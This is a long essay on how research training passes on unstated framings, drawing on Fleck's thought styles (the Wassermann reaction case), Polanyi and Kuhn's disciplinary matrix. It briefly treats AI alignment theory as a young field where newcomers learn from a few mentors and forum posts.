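# Thought Styles and Disciplinary Matrices: How Research Training Passes On Framings

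## Framings, beliefs and what training passes on

In research training, which usually takes several years, newcomers learn to do science from people who already do it. They attend lectures, read textbooks, work through problems that others have solved, listen to senior scientists argue, and take on a first project under supervision. Philosophers and historians of science have long asked what students learn from this besides facts and techniques. The best-known answers come from Ludwik Fleck, a microbiologist, in 1935; Michael Polanyi, a chemist, in the 1940s and 1950s; and Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian, from 1962. All three held that trained researchers have also absorbed a way of setting up problems and are mostly unaware of it.

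If they were right, the effect should matter most in a field where a few people train nearly everyone else and experiments seldom expose a badly posed question. AI alignment theory, which studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue intended aims, is such a field.

### One rolling ball, two questions

A framing is the set of assumptions that determines how a researcher describes a problem, what she would accept as an answer, and which questions occur to her.

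Suppose two people watch someone roll a ball across a wooden floor. The ball slows down and stops. One of them learned physics from followers of Aristotle, and the other learned it after Galileo. They can agree on everything there is to see, including the ball's position at each second. The Aristotelian asks what kept the ball going after it left the hand, because he assumes a body left to itself is at rest, so motion needs a cause. The Galilean asks what slowed the ball down, because she assumes a body left to itself keeps moving in a straight line at a steady speed, and only a change in its motion needs a cause.

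In *Science and the Modern World*, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1925) used this contrast to explain how modern physics began. He pointed out that the two sides would also measure a force differently, the Aristotelian by the speed it keeps up and the Galilean by the acceleration it produces. Whitehead found the same split in astronomy, where Kepler and Newton both wondered what forces keep the planets in their orbits. Kepler looked for something pushing each planet along its path, while Newton looked for something pulling it sideways, off the straight line it would otherwise follow. Someone who accepts Newton's framing can't answer Kepler's question but doesn't need to.

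Whitehead was careful not to make Aristotle look foolish. In everyday life things stop unless something keeps pushing them, so an observer who trusted experience had good reason to ask what sustains motion. Whitehead was illustrating a difference between ideas and did not investigate what Kepler's or Newton's teachers had taught them, so his example shows what a framing is but not where people get one.

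A belief is different, because a person will assert or deny it when asked. Two Galileans can share a framing but disagree about whether the floor or the air does more to slow the ball. Both know they could settle the question by running the ball in a vacuum. The Aristotelian and the Galilean have no such test as long as each explains the same measurements in their own terms.

A method is a procedure, such as timing the ball with a clock against marks on the floor. Both observers can use it, and a method developed under one framing can be used under another without much trouble. A researcher's framing still affects her choice of method, because her idea of what would count as an answer guides what she measures and how.

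Bias is the easiest of the three to confuse with a framing. A biased observer departs from a standard she accepts. She might round her timings in the direction she hopes for, but she can see the mistake when a colleague points it out. The Aristotelian may have timed the ball flawlessly, and pointing to his data will not change his mind, because his framing includes the standard by which he judges whether the data leave anything to explain. A framing can still be bad. Whitehead thought the Aristotelian assumption had blocked progress in physics for two thousand years. Careful work often corrects a bias, but it does not correct a framing when it is done within that framing.

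### Why a framing is harder to notice than a belief

Researchers state their beliefs in their papers. If one writes that a certain force is proportional to acceleration, a referee can ask for the evidence. Researchers seldom state a framing, though it influences which questions they choose. A referee who shares the framing will check whether the paper answers its question, not whether the question was a good one. Researchers don't have to defend a framing that they never state, and the questions it excludes leave no trace in the literature that might make a later reader suspicious.

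Whitehead advised critics examining the philosophy of a period to look for assumptions that all the rival camps make without knowing it, because "no other way of putting things has ever occurred to them". He thought these deserved more attention than the positions thinkers felt obliged to defend. Polanyi (1952), in *The Stability Of Beliefs*, drew a similar distinction between two ways of holding a belief. Someone can profess it, as a churchgoer does when reciting the Apostles' Creed, or hold it implicitly, by relying on a particular conceptual framework. Polanyi used the word "belief" for both. Using "belief" only for what people profess, and "framing" for what they hold implicitly, makes it easier to ask how anyone comes to have a framing without ever having agreed to it.

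Part of Polanyi's answer was apprenticeship. Gulick, in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, cites his remark that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up the rules of the art, including some that the master does not know explicitly. A supervisor in that position cannot warn her student about an assumption, because she could not state it herself. (Polanyi's own term "framework", as Gulick defines it, is broader than "framing". It takes in desires, skills and habits as well as presuppositions.)

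A text that makes no sense can sometimes bring a framing to light. In the summer of 1947 Kuhn, a graduate student in physics at Harvard, was reading Aristotle's *Physics* to prepare for a course on the history of science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, he could not follow Aristotle's account of motion while he read it with Newtonian assumptions, but it made sense once he adopted the categories of Aristotle's own time. Kuhn was in effect the Galilean of the example, and he discovered after years of training that another question about the ball was possible.

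Jarnicki and Greif (2022), in *The 'Aristotle Experience' Revisited*, compared the versions of the story that Kuhn gave over the years. At first he described a mismatch between the textbook picture of science and the historical sources. He began to describe a sudden revelation only later, after he had learned that an English translation of Fleck's book was on the way. His recollection is decent evidence that a physicist can notice a framing and set it aside, but poor evidence about how quickly that happens.

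A framing can also become a belief once somebody writes it down. Newton did this when he stated, as his first law of motion, that a body stays at rest or keeps moving uniformly in a straight line unless a force changes its state. Anyone could then dispute it, but Whitehead observed that nobody in the seventeenth century gave a reason for preferring the Galilean starting point to the Aristotelian one. Physicists accepted it as an ultimate fact and continued their work, which was going very well.

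### From Fleck to Kuhn

Fleck, a Polish-Jewish microbiologist working in Lvov (now Lviv), published his book on the genesis and development of a scientific fact in Basel in 1935. Few people read it, and Lorenzano, in *Los orígenes fleckianos del pensamiento de Kuhn*, reports that the publisher printed 640 copies and sold about 200. Polanyi was a physical chemist from Budapest who gave up laboratory work for philosophy. Shapin, in *An Example of the Good Life*, lists his chief works as *Science, Faith and Society* (1946), *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* appeared in 1962, a year after Fleck's death.

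Kuhn had read Fleck long before that. In Kuhn (1979), *Prólogo*, the Spanish version of his foreword to the English translation of Fleck's book, he wrote that he read the book in 1949 or early 1950, after a footnote in another philosopher's work led him to it. In his 1962 preface, he credited Fleck with anticipating many of his ideas. By the time he wrote the foreword, he was unsure what he had taken from the book. His German had been rusty and the medicine unfamiliar, and the lines he had drawn in the margins suggested to him that he had responded mainly to what was already on his mind. Jarnicki and Greif think the two theories are too similar for coincidence, but they concede that the evidence cannot settle how much Kuhn borrowed.

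Kuhn knew Fleck's book, so their agreement cannot count as two people independently reaching the same conclusion. All three writers argued from episodes in the history of science and from what they had seen as working scientists. None followed a group of students through training to measure what changed.

### Three claims of rising strength

"Training shapes how scientists think" can mean several things, and some of them are much easier to support than others.

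| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: training passes on vocabulary and methods. | Students of different mentors come to use different terms and techniques for the same problem. | Students' terms and techniques bear no relation to whom they learned from. |
| Middle: training also shifts which questions a researcher raises and values. | Given the same open material, people with different training propose and favour different questions, and their interests on entry do not account for it. | The differences were already there on entry, or people with different training favour the same questions. |
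| Strong: training makes some questions impossible to see. | Trained researchers cannot grasp a question that others grasp, even after patient explanation and with good reason to try. | Researchers who know only one framing raise the excluded question themselves, or take it up once someone explains it. |

Hardly anybody would dispute the weak claim, which makes it risky to rely on. It is easy to show that students end up talking like their supervisors and using the same techniques, and easy to mistake this for proof that they also think like them. A student may borrow the word "force" from a teacher and then ask a question the teacher never considered.

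The middle claim has its own difficulty, because students and supervisors choose each other. If everyone in a laboratory cares about the same three questions, the laboratory may have taught them to care or attracted people who already did. A survey of trained researchers cannot distinguish these explanations. Doing so requires asking newcomers what interests them before training starts and again later.

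The most common mistake with the strong claim is to assume that people who never ask a question are unable to grasp it. A physicist who never asks what keeps the ball moving may have thought of the question and found it dull, or judged that no journal would want the answer. Either explanation fits the middle claim. To support the strong claim, an investigator would have to ask her the question plainly and find that she could not grasp it. Since the investigator must be able to state the question, such a test can show at most that some people cannot grasp it, and no test can find a question that is beyond everyone.

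Fleck made a strong claim about the thought style, his name for a group's readiness to perceive in a certain direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, he wrote that people hardly ever notice the thought style of their own group, although in nearly every case it governs their thinking with "compulsive force". His wording allows for rare exceptions.

Kuhn's position is less clear. Milavec (1993) quotes him as saying that a trained student views situations "in the same gestalt", meaning as the same organised whole, as other specialists do. This is a claim about perception and does not by itself make any question impossible. But in the foreword to Fleck, Kuhn read him as suggesting that a group gives its members something like Kant's categories, the basic concepts a mind must have before it can think about anything. Kuhn called this idea extraordinarily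 problematic, but also much closer to his own position than Fleck's talk of social pressure. Polanyi stopped short of the strong claim. On Gulick's reading, he held that people can break out of an inadequate framework because they share basic tacit skills and remain in contact with a reality that can correct them.

Taken without qualification, the strong claim is false if even one trained person sees what her training was supposed to hide, and Kuhn seems to have done so when he read Aristotle. A defender can weaken the claim to say that training hides a question only until something from outside raises it. This version is much more believable, but it is about what researchers are likely to ask. That makes it close to the middle claim, and the evidence for it should be judged on that basis.

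### AI alignment and its newcomers

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, rather than other aims the systems pick up in training. Much of this research is experimental. Researchers test existing systems and look for ways to change how they behave. Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical part. A theorist might ask what it would mean for a system to accept correction from its operators even when correction interferes with its goal, or how a system should reason about a world that contains copies of itself. Such questions often concern systems that nobody has built, so an experiment can seldom show that a question is badly posed. The field is also young, with no standard textbook and few university courses, and many of its central ideas first appeared as posts on internet forums. Newcomers therefore tend to start with those posts and then look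 for one of the few established researchers who have time to take on a student. They learn which problems are worth posing largely from these two sources.

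## Fleck on thought styles and thought collectives

Fleck made the strongest claim of the three writers and drew it mainly from one case in his own profession. Between the wars he worked in laboratories and hospital departments in Lvov, several of which specialised in diagnosing syphilis. The German bacteriologist August Wassermann and his colleagues had introduced the best-known blood test for the disease, the Wassermann reaction, in 1906. According to *Spirochaetes, serology, and salvarsan*, a dissertation on the case, the "scientific fact" in the title of Fleck's 1935 book is that this reaction is related to syphilis. Fleck called this one of the best established facts in medicine and wanted to know how it had become one.

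### From foul blood to a laboratory test

The idea that syphilis fouled the blood was much older than the test. Engler, Renn and Schemmel recount in *Ludwik Fleck, Entstehung und Entwicklung einer wissenschaftlichen Tatsache* that people at every level of society had believed it for centuries. Nobody could have checked it, because nobody could say what the foulness was. Fleck called such a notion a proto-idea. It is too vague to be true or false by scientific standards, but researchers can use it to decide where to look.

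Pressure to research syphilis came from outside the laboratory. The disease was embarrassing and could ruin a reputation, so the public demanded action. The German government helped organise research teams, partly because it wanted German scientists to outdo those of other nations. Fleck suggested that medicine had made less progress against tuberculosis because people thought of it as romantic, a claim that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls controversial.

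In the test, when antibodies bind to their antigen, the material they react to, they use up complement, another component of blood. The technician then adds red blood cells and antibodies against those cells. If any complement is left, the cells burst and the result is negative. Otherwise they stay whole and the result is positive. With the same procedure, a laboratory can use known antibodies to look for antigen in a patient's tissue, or known antigen to look for antibodies in a patient's blood.

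Wassermann's team put its hopes in the search for antigen, reporting positive results for 64 of 69 extracts from syphilitic patients and negative results for all 14 controls. The antibody test was positive in barely 15 to 20 percent of confirmed cases. A few years later, nobody could reproduce the antigen results, and the antibody test was detecting 70 to 90 percent of cases. In a passage quoted in Stump's *The Role of Skill in Experimentation*, Fleck wrote that no one could say exactly when this change happened or name anyone who had deliberately brought it about. Many laboratory workers had adjusted the quantities of serum, prepared the extracts with alcohol instead of water, and changed how they read a sample in which only some cells had burst.

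Within two years of the first publication, several teams found that the test still distinguished syphilitic from healthy patients when they replaced the syphilitic extract with extract of healthy tissue, or even of beef heart. Wassermann had wrongly believed that he was observing only syphilis antibodies reacting with syphilis antigen, but the test worked and doctors went on using it.

Fleck then compared Wassermann's early papers with the account of the discovery that Wassermann wrote fifteen years later. By then Wassermann remembered aiming for the result he got. In Fleck's words, the meandering development "had become a straight, goal-directed path". Fleck thought Wassermann had absorbed the finished knowledge so thoroughly that he could no longer recall seeing the problem any other way, and did not accuse him of lying.

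### The two definitions

Fleck concluded that it is misleading to credit one person with discovering the relation between the reaction and syphilis. He attributed the discovery to a group, and he needed one term for the group and another for what its members shared.

Fleck defined a thought collective as a community of people who exchange ideas or keep up intellectual contact. The definition requires contact but not agreement. Two people in conversation form a collective that ends when they stop talking. Other collectives last for generations and set up schools and ceremonies for admitting members. Almost everyone belongs to several, so a scientist may also be a member of a church, a political party and a mountaineering club.

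A thought style is the readiness of such a group to perceive in a particular direction, together with what Fleck called the "corresponding mental and objective assimilation of what has been so perceived". It is marked by the problems that interest the collective, the judgments its members consider evident, and the methods they use to find things out. It may also come with a characteristic way of writing. The serologists of 1906, who studied reactions in blood serum, were interested in how to detect an infection from blood. They considered it evident that every infectious disease has its own microbe and every microbe its own antibody. Their method was the chain of reactions described above, checked against controls. A thought style is therefore broader than a framing, which includes the problems and the evident judgments but not the methods or the trained perception.

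According to Fleck, a thought style develops without anyone designing it, as researchers pass on ideas and partly misunderstand them. One researcher explains an idea to another, who attaches slightly different associations to it and passes it on. After enough of these exchanges, little may remain of what the first person meant, and the idea belongs to no one in particular. Fleck added that members of a thought collective usually cannot say afterwards when their style began or who started it. If he was right, supervisors pass on assumptions that they did not choose and whose origin they do not know.

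### Active and passive elements

Fleck distinguished the active elements of knowledge, which the collective contributes, from the passive ones, which follow whether its members like them or not. So he did not believe that a collective could make up facts at will.

His clearest example comes from chemistry. Atomic weights have no natural unit, so chemists chose by agreement to set oxygen at 16. Hydrogen then had to be 1.008, because they could not choose the ratio between the two weights. If they had set oxygen at 100, hydrogen would have been 6.3, but oxygen would still have been about 15.87 times as heavy.

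Even this ratio depends on an assumption. Chemists can weigh the oxygen and hydrogen that combine to form water, and they find about 7.94 grams of oxygen for each gram of hydrogen. To work out the weights of single atoms, they also have to know how many atoms of each kind water contains. With two of hydrogen to one of oxygen, hydrogen comes out at 1.008. John Dalton, who proposed the modern atomic theory, assumed one of each, so the same measurements would have given him 2.016. A chemist who takes the formula for granted experiences 1.008 as simply given. Fleck similarly said that the concepts of element and atom came from "collective imagination", but that their usefulness in chemistry does not depend on who is using them.

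Definitions of disease work the same way. In the nineteenth century some doctors defined syphilis as the "carnal scourge", which included gonorrhoea and other venereal diseases, while others defined it as the disease that mercury cures. Suppose a doctor from each group gave mercury to a man with gonorrhoea and it did not help. Given their definitions, the first doctor had to conclude that mercury sometimes fails against the carnal scourge, and the second that the man did not have syphilis. But Fleck thought doctors could not choose their definitions at will, because they inherit them along with the rest of the style.

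Researchers first encounter a passive element as an obstacle. In Fleck's account, quoted by Engler and colleagues, a fact begins as "a signal of resistance in the chaotic initial thinking", becomes a constraint on what one can think, and ends as a form that one perceives directly and no longer experiences as a conclusion.

### How a newcomer learns to see

Future scientists usually first learn about their field from popular books. A specialist writing for the public has to leave out the complications and writes as an authority, replacing the "as we tried to prove" of a journal article with "science has proven". Readers learn about a discovery but not about the people who put it together, so their first impression is that the field's facts were simply there to be found.

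Specialists with a broad view of the field then write textbooks. They choose among the cautious and partly conflicting claims in the journals and adjust them until they fit together. Fleck wrote that the textbook "changes the subjective judgment of an author into a proven fact". A student who learns from it has little chance of knowing what it leaves out.

Then the student starts doing experiments under supervision. Fleck thought nobody could get reliable results from the Wassermann reaction just by reading Wassermann's reports. Workers who diluted the extract too quickly or too slowly got irregular results. Adding a new member to a team could change its results, even if the newcomer was skilled, because the team members had learned to work in time with one another. Fleck called what they had acquired the "serological touch".

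Practice also changes what the student notices. Fleck imagined bringing a layperson into a laboratory and asking for a description of an experiment. The description would be long and full of accidental details, and would leave out what mattered to the scientists. An honest one, he thought, would be "I have a chaos". A medical student starts out in much the same position. Teachers show her many cases of a disease alongside cases of other diseases, and tell her how each disease usually develops. Eventually she recognises the disease at a glance, as readers recognise the letter A in any handwriting without being able to say how.

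Fleck thought that this skill often had a drawback. Löwy (2016), in *Fleck the Public Health Expert*, explains that Fleck drew on Gestalt psychology, the study of how people perceive organised wholes. He took from it the idea that the brain can learn only a limited number of patterns, so someone who learns to see one set may lose the ability to see another. A bacteriologist misses changes in a patient's skin that are obvious to a dermatologist, the dermatologist cannot pick out the bacteria in a blood sample, and neither notices the change of mood that a psychiatrist sees immediately.

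These examples do not show that training causes a loss. A dermatologist who never studied blood samples would miss the bacteria whether or not his training had taken away any ability he once had. Showing a loss would require finding students who could see something before their training but not after it. Fleck also stated his conclusion in a way that is hard to test. He wrote that an expert "can no longer escape the bonds of tradition", for otherwise he would not be an expert. A trained scientist who does escape is therefore not a counterexample, because he does not meet Fleck's definition of an expert.

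Fleck also described the benefits of initiation into a thought style. Other people introduce a researcher to the style, he said, but the experience she acquires personally gives her the capacity for "active and independent cognition". Without any style, she would still see chaos.

### Specialists, the public and the mood they share

When a thought style becomes elaborate enough, the collective divides into two circles. The small esoteric circle consists of the specialists who develop the style. The larger exoteric circle around it consists of people who accept the style but do not shape it, such as school science teachers, engineers and interested readers. A scientist belongs to the esoteric circle of her own specialty and to the exoteric circles of many others, since she has to take most of science on trust.

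A specialist reports the same finding differently to readers in the two circles. Löwy retells Fleck's example of a throat swab from a sick child. When the bacteriologist writes to the family doctor, who needs a diagnosis, he leaves out his doubts and reports that the sample contains bacilli typical of diphtheria. When he writes to another bacteriologist, he describes the organisms at greater length and says only that they are probably diphtheria bacilli, a judgment he bases partly on their having come from a sick child's throat.

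The specialists then hear their own opinion repeated by people who learned it from them, and take this as confirmation. They also depend on the outer circle for support, and Fleck thought fields without outside support achieve little. He believed the balance between the circles affects a collective's character. If the specialists are stronger, they isolate themselves, demand obedience, and judge new ideas by the teaching of some past master. He thought most religious collectives are like this. If the outer circle is stronger, the specialists have to win its trust, and in principle anyone may check a claim. He put science in this group, although he conceded that people who miss schooling when young have practically no chance of joining.

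Members of a collective also share a mood. They feel that they are colleagues or comrades, and are wary of strangers who use unfamiliar words. Fleck thought that all thinking involves emotion, so he did not regard this mood as a distortion of otherwise neutral thinking. When everyone in a group feels the same way about something, they don't notice the feeling, and they call their attitude objective.

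Part of the mood is in the vocabulary. Fleck wrote that a technical term is "not only a name but also a slogan", with a "thought-charm" of its own. Serologists, for example, called a reaction "specific" when an antibody reacted with only one antigen. They hoped to find such reactions, so calling a reaction specific both described and recommended it. Students who master such words feel that they have joined a group, and Fleck compared the experience to a sacrament.

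### How members protect a style

Contradictory evidence seldom overturns a thought style, according to Fleck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects his reasons from several works. Most of them are things that members do without meaning to:

- They take the meanings of their words to be objective, so a person who disputes the system seems not to understand the words.
- They use instruments that embody earlier results of the style and lead their thinking back to it.
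- They notice the facts that fit, because their training has prepared them to.
- They pass over facts that do not fit. Physicists knew for decades that the planet Mercury did not move quite as Newton's mechanics required, but did not mention it to the general public. They began to describe the deviation in detail once Einstein's general theory of relativity had explained it.
- When they can no longer ignore such a fact, they try to show that it is compatible with the style after all.
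- They work on problems that arise within their own style, which they can usually solve, and regard problems from other styles as unimportant or meaningless.
- They sometimes observe what they expect when it is not there, and colleagues confirm the observation.
- They regard fellow members as normal and authoritative, and everyone else as more or less abnormal.

Fleck saw mistaken confirmation at first hand as a prisoner in Buchenwald, where he worked on a typhus vaccine for the SS. In *Ludwik Fleck and the Sociology of Knowledge*, Harwood (1986) recounts that one team there, whose members knew no bacteriology, convinced themselves that their findings were valid, until particular events gradually undermined their certainty.

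Some items on the list are also sensible research habits. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics, looked for an unseen planet that might be pulling on it, and found Neptune. They tried the same approach with Mercury and found no such planet. Nobody could have known beforehand which search would succeed, so defending their assumptions does not by itself show that scientists are unable to question them.

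### Why other people's styles look arbitrary

People who meet an unfamiliar thought style tend to see it as made up, or in Fleck's phrase, "a free flight of fancy". Fleck explained this by distinguishing a style's active elements, which are its assumptions, from its passive elements, which are the results that follow from them. Members of a collective hardly notice their own assumptions, because everyone around them takes these for granted. They do notice the results, which they cannot change and which therefore feel like reality. An outsider notices the assumptions because he does not share them, and so he does not feel bound by the results.

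An early writer who reported that mercury can make the carnal scourge worse may have observed his patients accurately and drawn the only conclusion that his definition of the disease allowed. A modern doctor will probably think the writer was confused. To understand the report, the doctor would have to accept the old definition for a while, and arguments won't bring him to do that, because the two sides understand the words differently (the problem Kuhn later called incommensurability). Fleck thought that an outsider has to learn a style from the beginning, as students do. A simplified account, which Fleck called propaganda rather than argument, can give the outsider partial understanding.

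### The charge of relativism

Fleck needed the passive elements to explain why facts are not inventions. Stump objects that they can't explain this, because Fleck also said that nobody can completely separate them from the active ones. Harwood thinks "active" and "passive" are little more than new names for "subjective" and "objective". Dalton's formula for water partly supports Stump, since hydrogen's atomic weight of 1.008 looks purely passive until someone asks which formula it assumes. But once chemists agree on the formula and on an atomic weight of 16 for oxygen, they can work out exactly what follows. The distinction is therefore useful, as long as nobody expects it to sort all knowledge into active and passive.

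Stump prefers an idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who pointed out that some experimental effects survive when the theory behind them collapses. The experimenters who invented the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, believed that electricity was a fluid. Physicists gave up the fluid theory, but the jar still works, and they now call it a capacitor. The Wassermann reaction also survived the collapse of its theory. Stump concludes that Fleck should not have combined theory and laboratory skill in one thought style, since scientists can keep the skill and discard the theory.

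A second objection is that Fleck contradicted himself. He said that facts depend on a thought style, yet he also called Wassermann's belief about what his test detected "completely mistaken". If the belief fitted the serologists' style, by what standard was it wrong?

The beef-heart experiments suggest that a fact can depend on a thought style without the style determining what the fact will be. Serologists assumed that antibodies react only with their own antigen, and they built the test on that assumption. When they checked the test with controls, they found a reaction that the assumption ruled out. Only someone trained in serology could have understood this result, so in that sense it depended on the style, but the serologists had not expected it and could not make it go away. Members of a thought collective can therefore discover from the inside that one of their basic assumptions is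 false.

This answers the charge that Fleck reduced truth to agreement. It also counts against his own remark that a thought style exerts an almost absolute compulsion, since people trained to believe in specificity took only about two years to find that it failed in this case. They could do this because they had an experiment whose results could contradict that belief.

Fleck denied being a relativist. He argued that a statement cannot be true for one collective and false for another, because once the two sides understand it differently it is no longer the same statement. Löwy asks what happens to someone who uses one style in the morning and another in the afternoon, as Fleck did when he moved between research and routine hospital work. Such a person would have to judge the same statement both ways. Fleck's remarks on truth also vary. In 1946 he wrote that science was no closer to an objective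 picture of the world than a hundred years before, but Engler and colleagues cite passages in which he describes science as collecting as many passive connections as it can and so approaching an ideal of objective truth.

### How large a thought style is

Fleck never settled how many people share a thought style. Harwood found him applying the term to modern science as a whole, to single disciplines, and even to individual scientists. The term also covers so many things (perception, questions, acceptable solutions, methods, habits and mood) that Harwood complains it means little more than "presupposition". Anyone who uses it for a particular group has to say who belongs and which assumptions they share.

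Harwood's other complaint is about Fleck's repeated claim that a style compels scientists to see and think in certain ways. A style is something a historian infers from what a group does, and it cannot force anyone to do anything. If there is pressure, it comes from other people, such as a supervisor who finds a question pointless. An irresistible compulsion is also hard to reconcile with Fleck's view that scientists bring in meanings from the other collectives they belong to, so that shared terms keep shifting. He thought discovery would be impossible without this.

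Hacking's styles of reasoning, a term he took with some reservation from the historian A. C. Crombie, are larger than Fleck's thought styles. Examples are mathematical proof, statistical analysis and classification by comparison. They last for centuries and are used in many fields. An actuary and an epidemiologist who never communicate can both reason statistically, so they share a style of reasoning without forming a thought collective. The beef-heart results cast doubt on a central assumption of the serologists' thought style, but serologists went on using experiments and percentages. Stump considers Hacking's notion narrower than Fleck's because it leaves out experimental practice, but this is debatable, since Crombie's list includes experimental exploration. For research training, the difference in scale matters more. A student can learn statistics from almost anyone, but she has to learn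 from the people in her laboratory which uses of statistics they consider worthwhile.

### Disputes over the history

Fleck's theory rests heavily on one case, the Wassermann reaction, so mistakes about that case matter. Hedfors (2006), in *The reading of Ludwik Fleck*, went back to his German sources and to the science in his account, which most modern readers had neglected. She considers his use of the sources highly selective. She also suspects that he got his main ideas from the debate over quantum physics in the journal *Die Naturwissenschaften* around 1930. Fleck was not qualified to write about physics, so on her view he looked for episodes in medicine that illustrated what the physicists were saying. If so, the Wassermann case illustrates the theory more than it gave rise to it.

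Later research on the years 1906 to 1912 disputes several parts of Fleck's account. He seems to have misread the switch from antigen to antibodies and paid too little attention to the role of hospital medicine. He also underrated a bitter quarrel over who deserved credit for the test, and his claim that collective experience had grossly distorted the participants' memories now looks implausible. The quarrel is a more ordinary explanation for Wassermann's tidy recollection, since a man defending his claim to an invention has a reason to remember aiming at it all along. Fleck's account of the zigzag course from false assumptions to a usable test holds up much better.

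In 1905 two researchers in Berlin, John Siegel and Fritz Schaudinn, each announced a different microbe as the cause of syphilis. Fleck speculated that if Siegel's had won enough support, medicine would have developed another, equally coherent picture of the disease. But the two men had studied under the same professor, used the same microscopes and stains, and published in the same journals, and both had powerful backers. Within half a year nearly all their colleagues had accepted Schaudinn's microbe and rejected Siegel's. Differences in training or support are therefore unlikely to explain the outcome.

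## Kuhn's disciplinary matrix

Harwood complained that Fleck's "thought style" covered too many things. Readers made the same complaint about Kuhn's "paradigm". In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) introduced paradigms as widely recognised achievements that give a community "model problems and solutions" for a time. But he also used the word for a community's whole outlook, and for much in between. In a 1969 postscript he replaced it with two terms. An exemplar is a solved problem that students learn to imitate. A disciplinary matrix is everything members of a scientific community share that explains why they agree in their professional judgments.

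### Twenty-one senses of one word

Margaret Masterman, who worked in computer science, compiled an index to Kuhn's book. In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, she counted at least twenty-one senses of "paradigm" in the book and sorted them into three groups. Sometimes Kuhn meant a set of beliefs or a way of seeing the world. Sometimes he meant an achievement that a group recognises and builds on, much as lawyers build on a judicial decision. And sometimes he meant a particular thing that researchers use, such as a textbook, an instrument or an analogy.

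Masterman admired the book and wanted to rescue its main idea. Philosophers had taken a paradigm to be a basic theory or a general world view. She thought they had missed Kuhn's observation that researchers in a young science can solve problems before they have a theory, by following habits that have worked. But she also saw that if a paradigm is an achievement others have already recognised, it is hard to explain how the first people in a new field know they are following one.

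### A community defined by its paradigm

Kuhn found a different circle in his own definitions. He had defined a paradigm as what the members of a scientific community share, and a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm. If a historian finds two chemists who disagree about the basic problems of chemistry, she can always say that they belong to different communities, so no evidence could show that a community lacks a paradigm.

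Kuhn's solution was to identify the community first and then examine what its members share. For a large group such as physicists or organic chemists, an investigator can look at people's degrees, the societies they belong to and the journals they read. Smaller groups are harder to find. Kuhn's example was the phage group, biologists who studied the viruses that infect bacteria. To identify its members before the group became famous, an investigator would have had to know who attended which conferences and who sent drafts to, corresponded with or cited whom. Kuhn expected this method to produce communities of about a hundred people, and sometimes far fewer. Sociologists were still developing the techniques, and he assumed they would succeed.

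He also warned against assuming that every subject has its own community. Physics had no community of its own until the mid-nineteenth century, when parts of mathematics and experimental natural philosophy merged.

The solution works only if the investigator identifies a community's members by outward signs such as training, reading and contacts. But Kuhn also describes the members as having drawn similar lessons from their reading and largely agreeing in their judgments. An investigator who selects members by their agreement cannot then present that agreement as a finding.

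### The four components

Kuhn named four components of the matrix and did not claim that his list was complete. The following example, adapted from one of Kuhn's, shows how they might affect a researcher's choice of problem. A physics student applies a very high voltage to a wire and finds that the ratio of voltage to current has changed. She has to decide whether the change is worth a project.

**Symbolic generalizations** are statements that members use without question and can easily put into mathematical or logical form. Examples are Newton's second law, *f* = *ma*, and Ohm's law, *I* = *V*/*R*, which relates current, voltage and resistance. Members need such statements to apply mathematics to their problems. Many are partly laws and partly definitions, and Kuhn's *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* uses Ohm's law to show why this matters. Suppose a student finds that the current through a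 wire is no longer proportional to the voltage when the voltage is high. If her group defines resistance as voltage divided by current, the law cannot fail, and she has discovered that the wire's resistance changes with voltage. Another group might determine resistance with a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit for comparing an unknown resistance with known ones. In that group, she would have discovered that the law fails at high voltage. The first group would probably study the wire next, and the second the limits of the law. At lower voltages, neither group had any reason to notice that their definitions differed.

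**Shared models** range from convenient analogies to convictions about what exists. Physicists may picture the molecules of a gas as tiny billiard balls without believing that they are. But they mean literally that heat is the kinetic energy of a body's parts, and Kuhn called such a commitment metaphysical. Another of his analogies treats an electric circuit as a steady flow of water. A student who pictures the current this way may look for something in the wire that obstructs it, as a narrowed pipe obstructs water. Kuhn thought models help determine which explanations a group accepts, which puzzles it considers unsolved and how much each one matters. They are therefore the component of the matrix closest to a framing. But members of a group can work together without sharing them. In the early nineteenth century, chemists used Dalton's rules about the weights in which elements combine while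 disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed.

**Values** are the standards by which members judge predictions and theories. Predictions should be accurate, and preferably quantitative. Theories should be simple, consistent and plausible, and should let scientists state and solve puzzles. These standards would help the student decide whether the change she measured is large enough to matter or falls within the error her field tolerates. Scientists in different fields are more likely to share values than formulas or models.

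People who share values can still apply them differently. Einstein and Bohr both valued consistency and knew that the early quantum theory lacked it. Einstein found this intolerable and thought normal research could not continue, while Bohr expected ordinary work to remove the difficulty. Scientists tend to agree about whether a prediction is accurate, but they often disagree about whether a theory is simple or plausible. They may also have to choose between values, since one theory can be more accurate but less consistent than another. In such cases, Kuhn thought, a scientist's personality and past experience influence the choice. He considered this useful because a community would have few revolutions if nobody pursued new ideas, but would get nowhere if everyone pursued every new idea, since ordinary research eventually explains most anomalies and most new theories turn out to be wrong.

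**Exemplars** are the solved problems that students meet in textbooks, laboratories and examinations, along with solutions they later find in journals. Physics students learn about balls on inclined planes, pendulums and the orbits of planets, and they practise with instruments such as the Wheatstone bridge. A student who has measured resistance with a bridge in class already has some idea of what a solution to a high-voltage problem would look like. Beginners in physics all learn the same exemplars, but specialists go on to different ones, so exemplars distinguish specialties better than equations do. Solid-state physicists and field theorists, for example, both use the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but share only its simpler applications.

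In *Second Thoughts*, Kuhn wrote that a change in any one of these components can alter which problems a group works on and how it checks its answers. This comes close to the middle claim, but he added that he would not defend so general a thesis there. His Ohm's law case, which is imaginary, shows how a definition learned in training could lead two groups to pursue different research. It doesn't support the strong claim, because either group could explain its definition to the other in a few minutes.

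### How the matrix differs from a thought style

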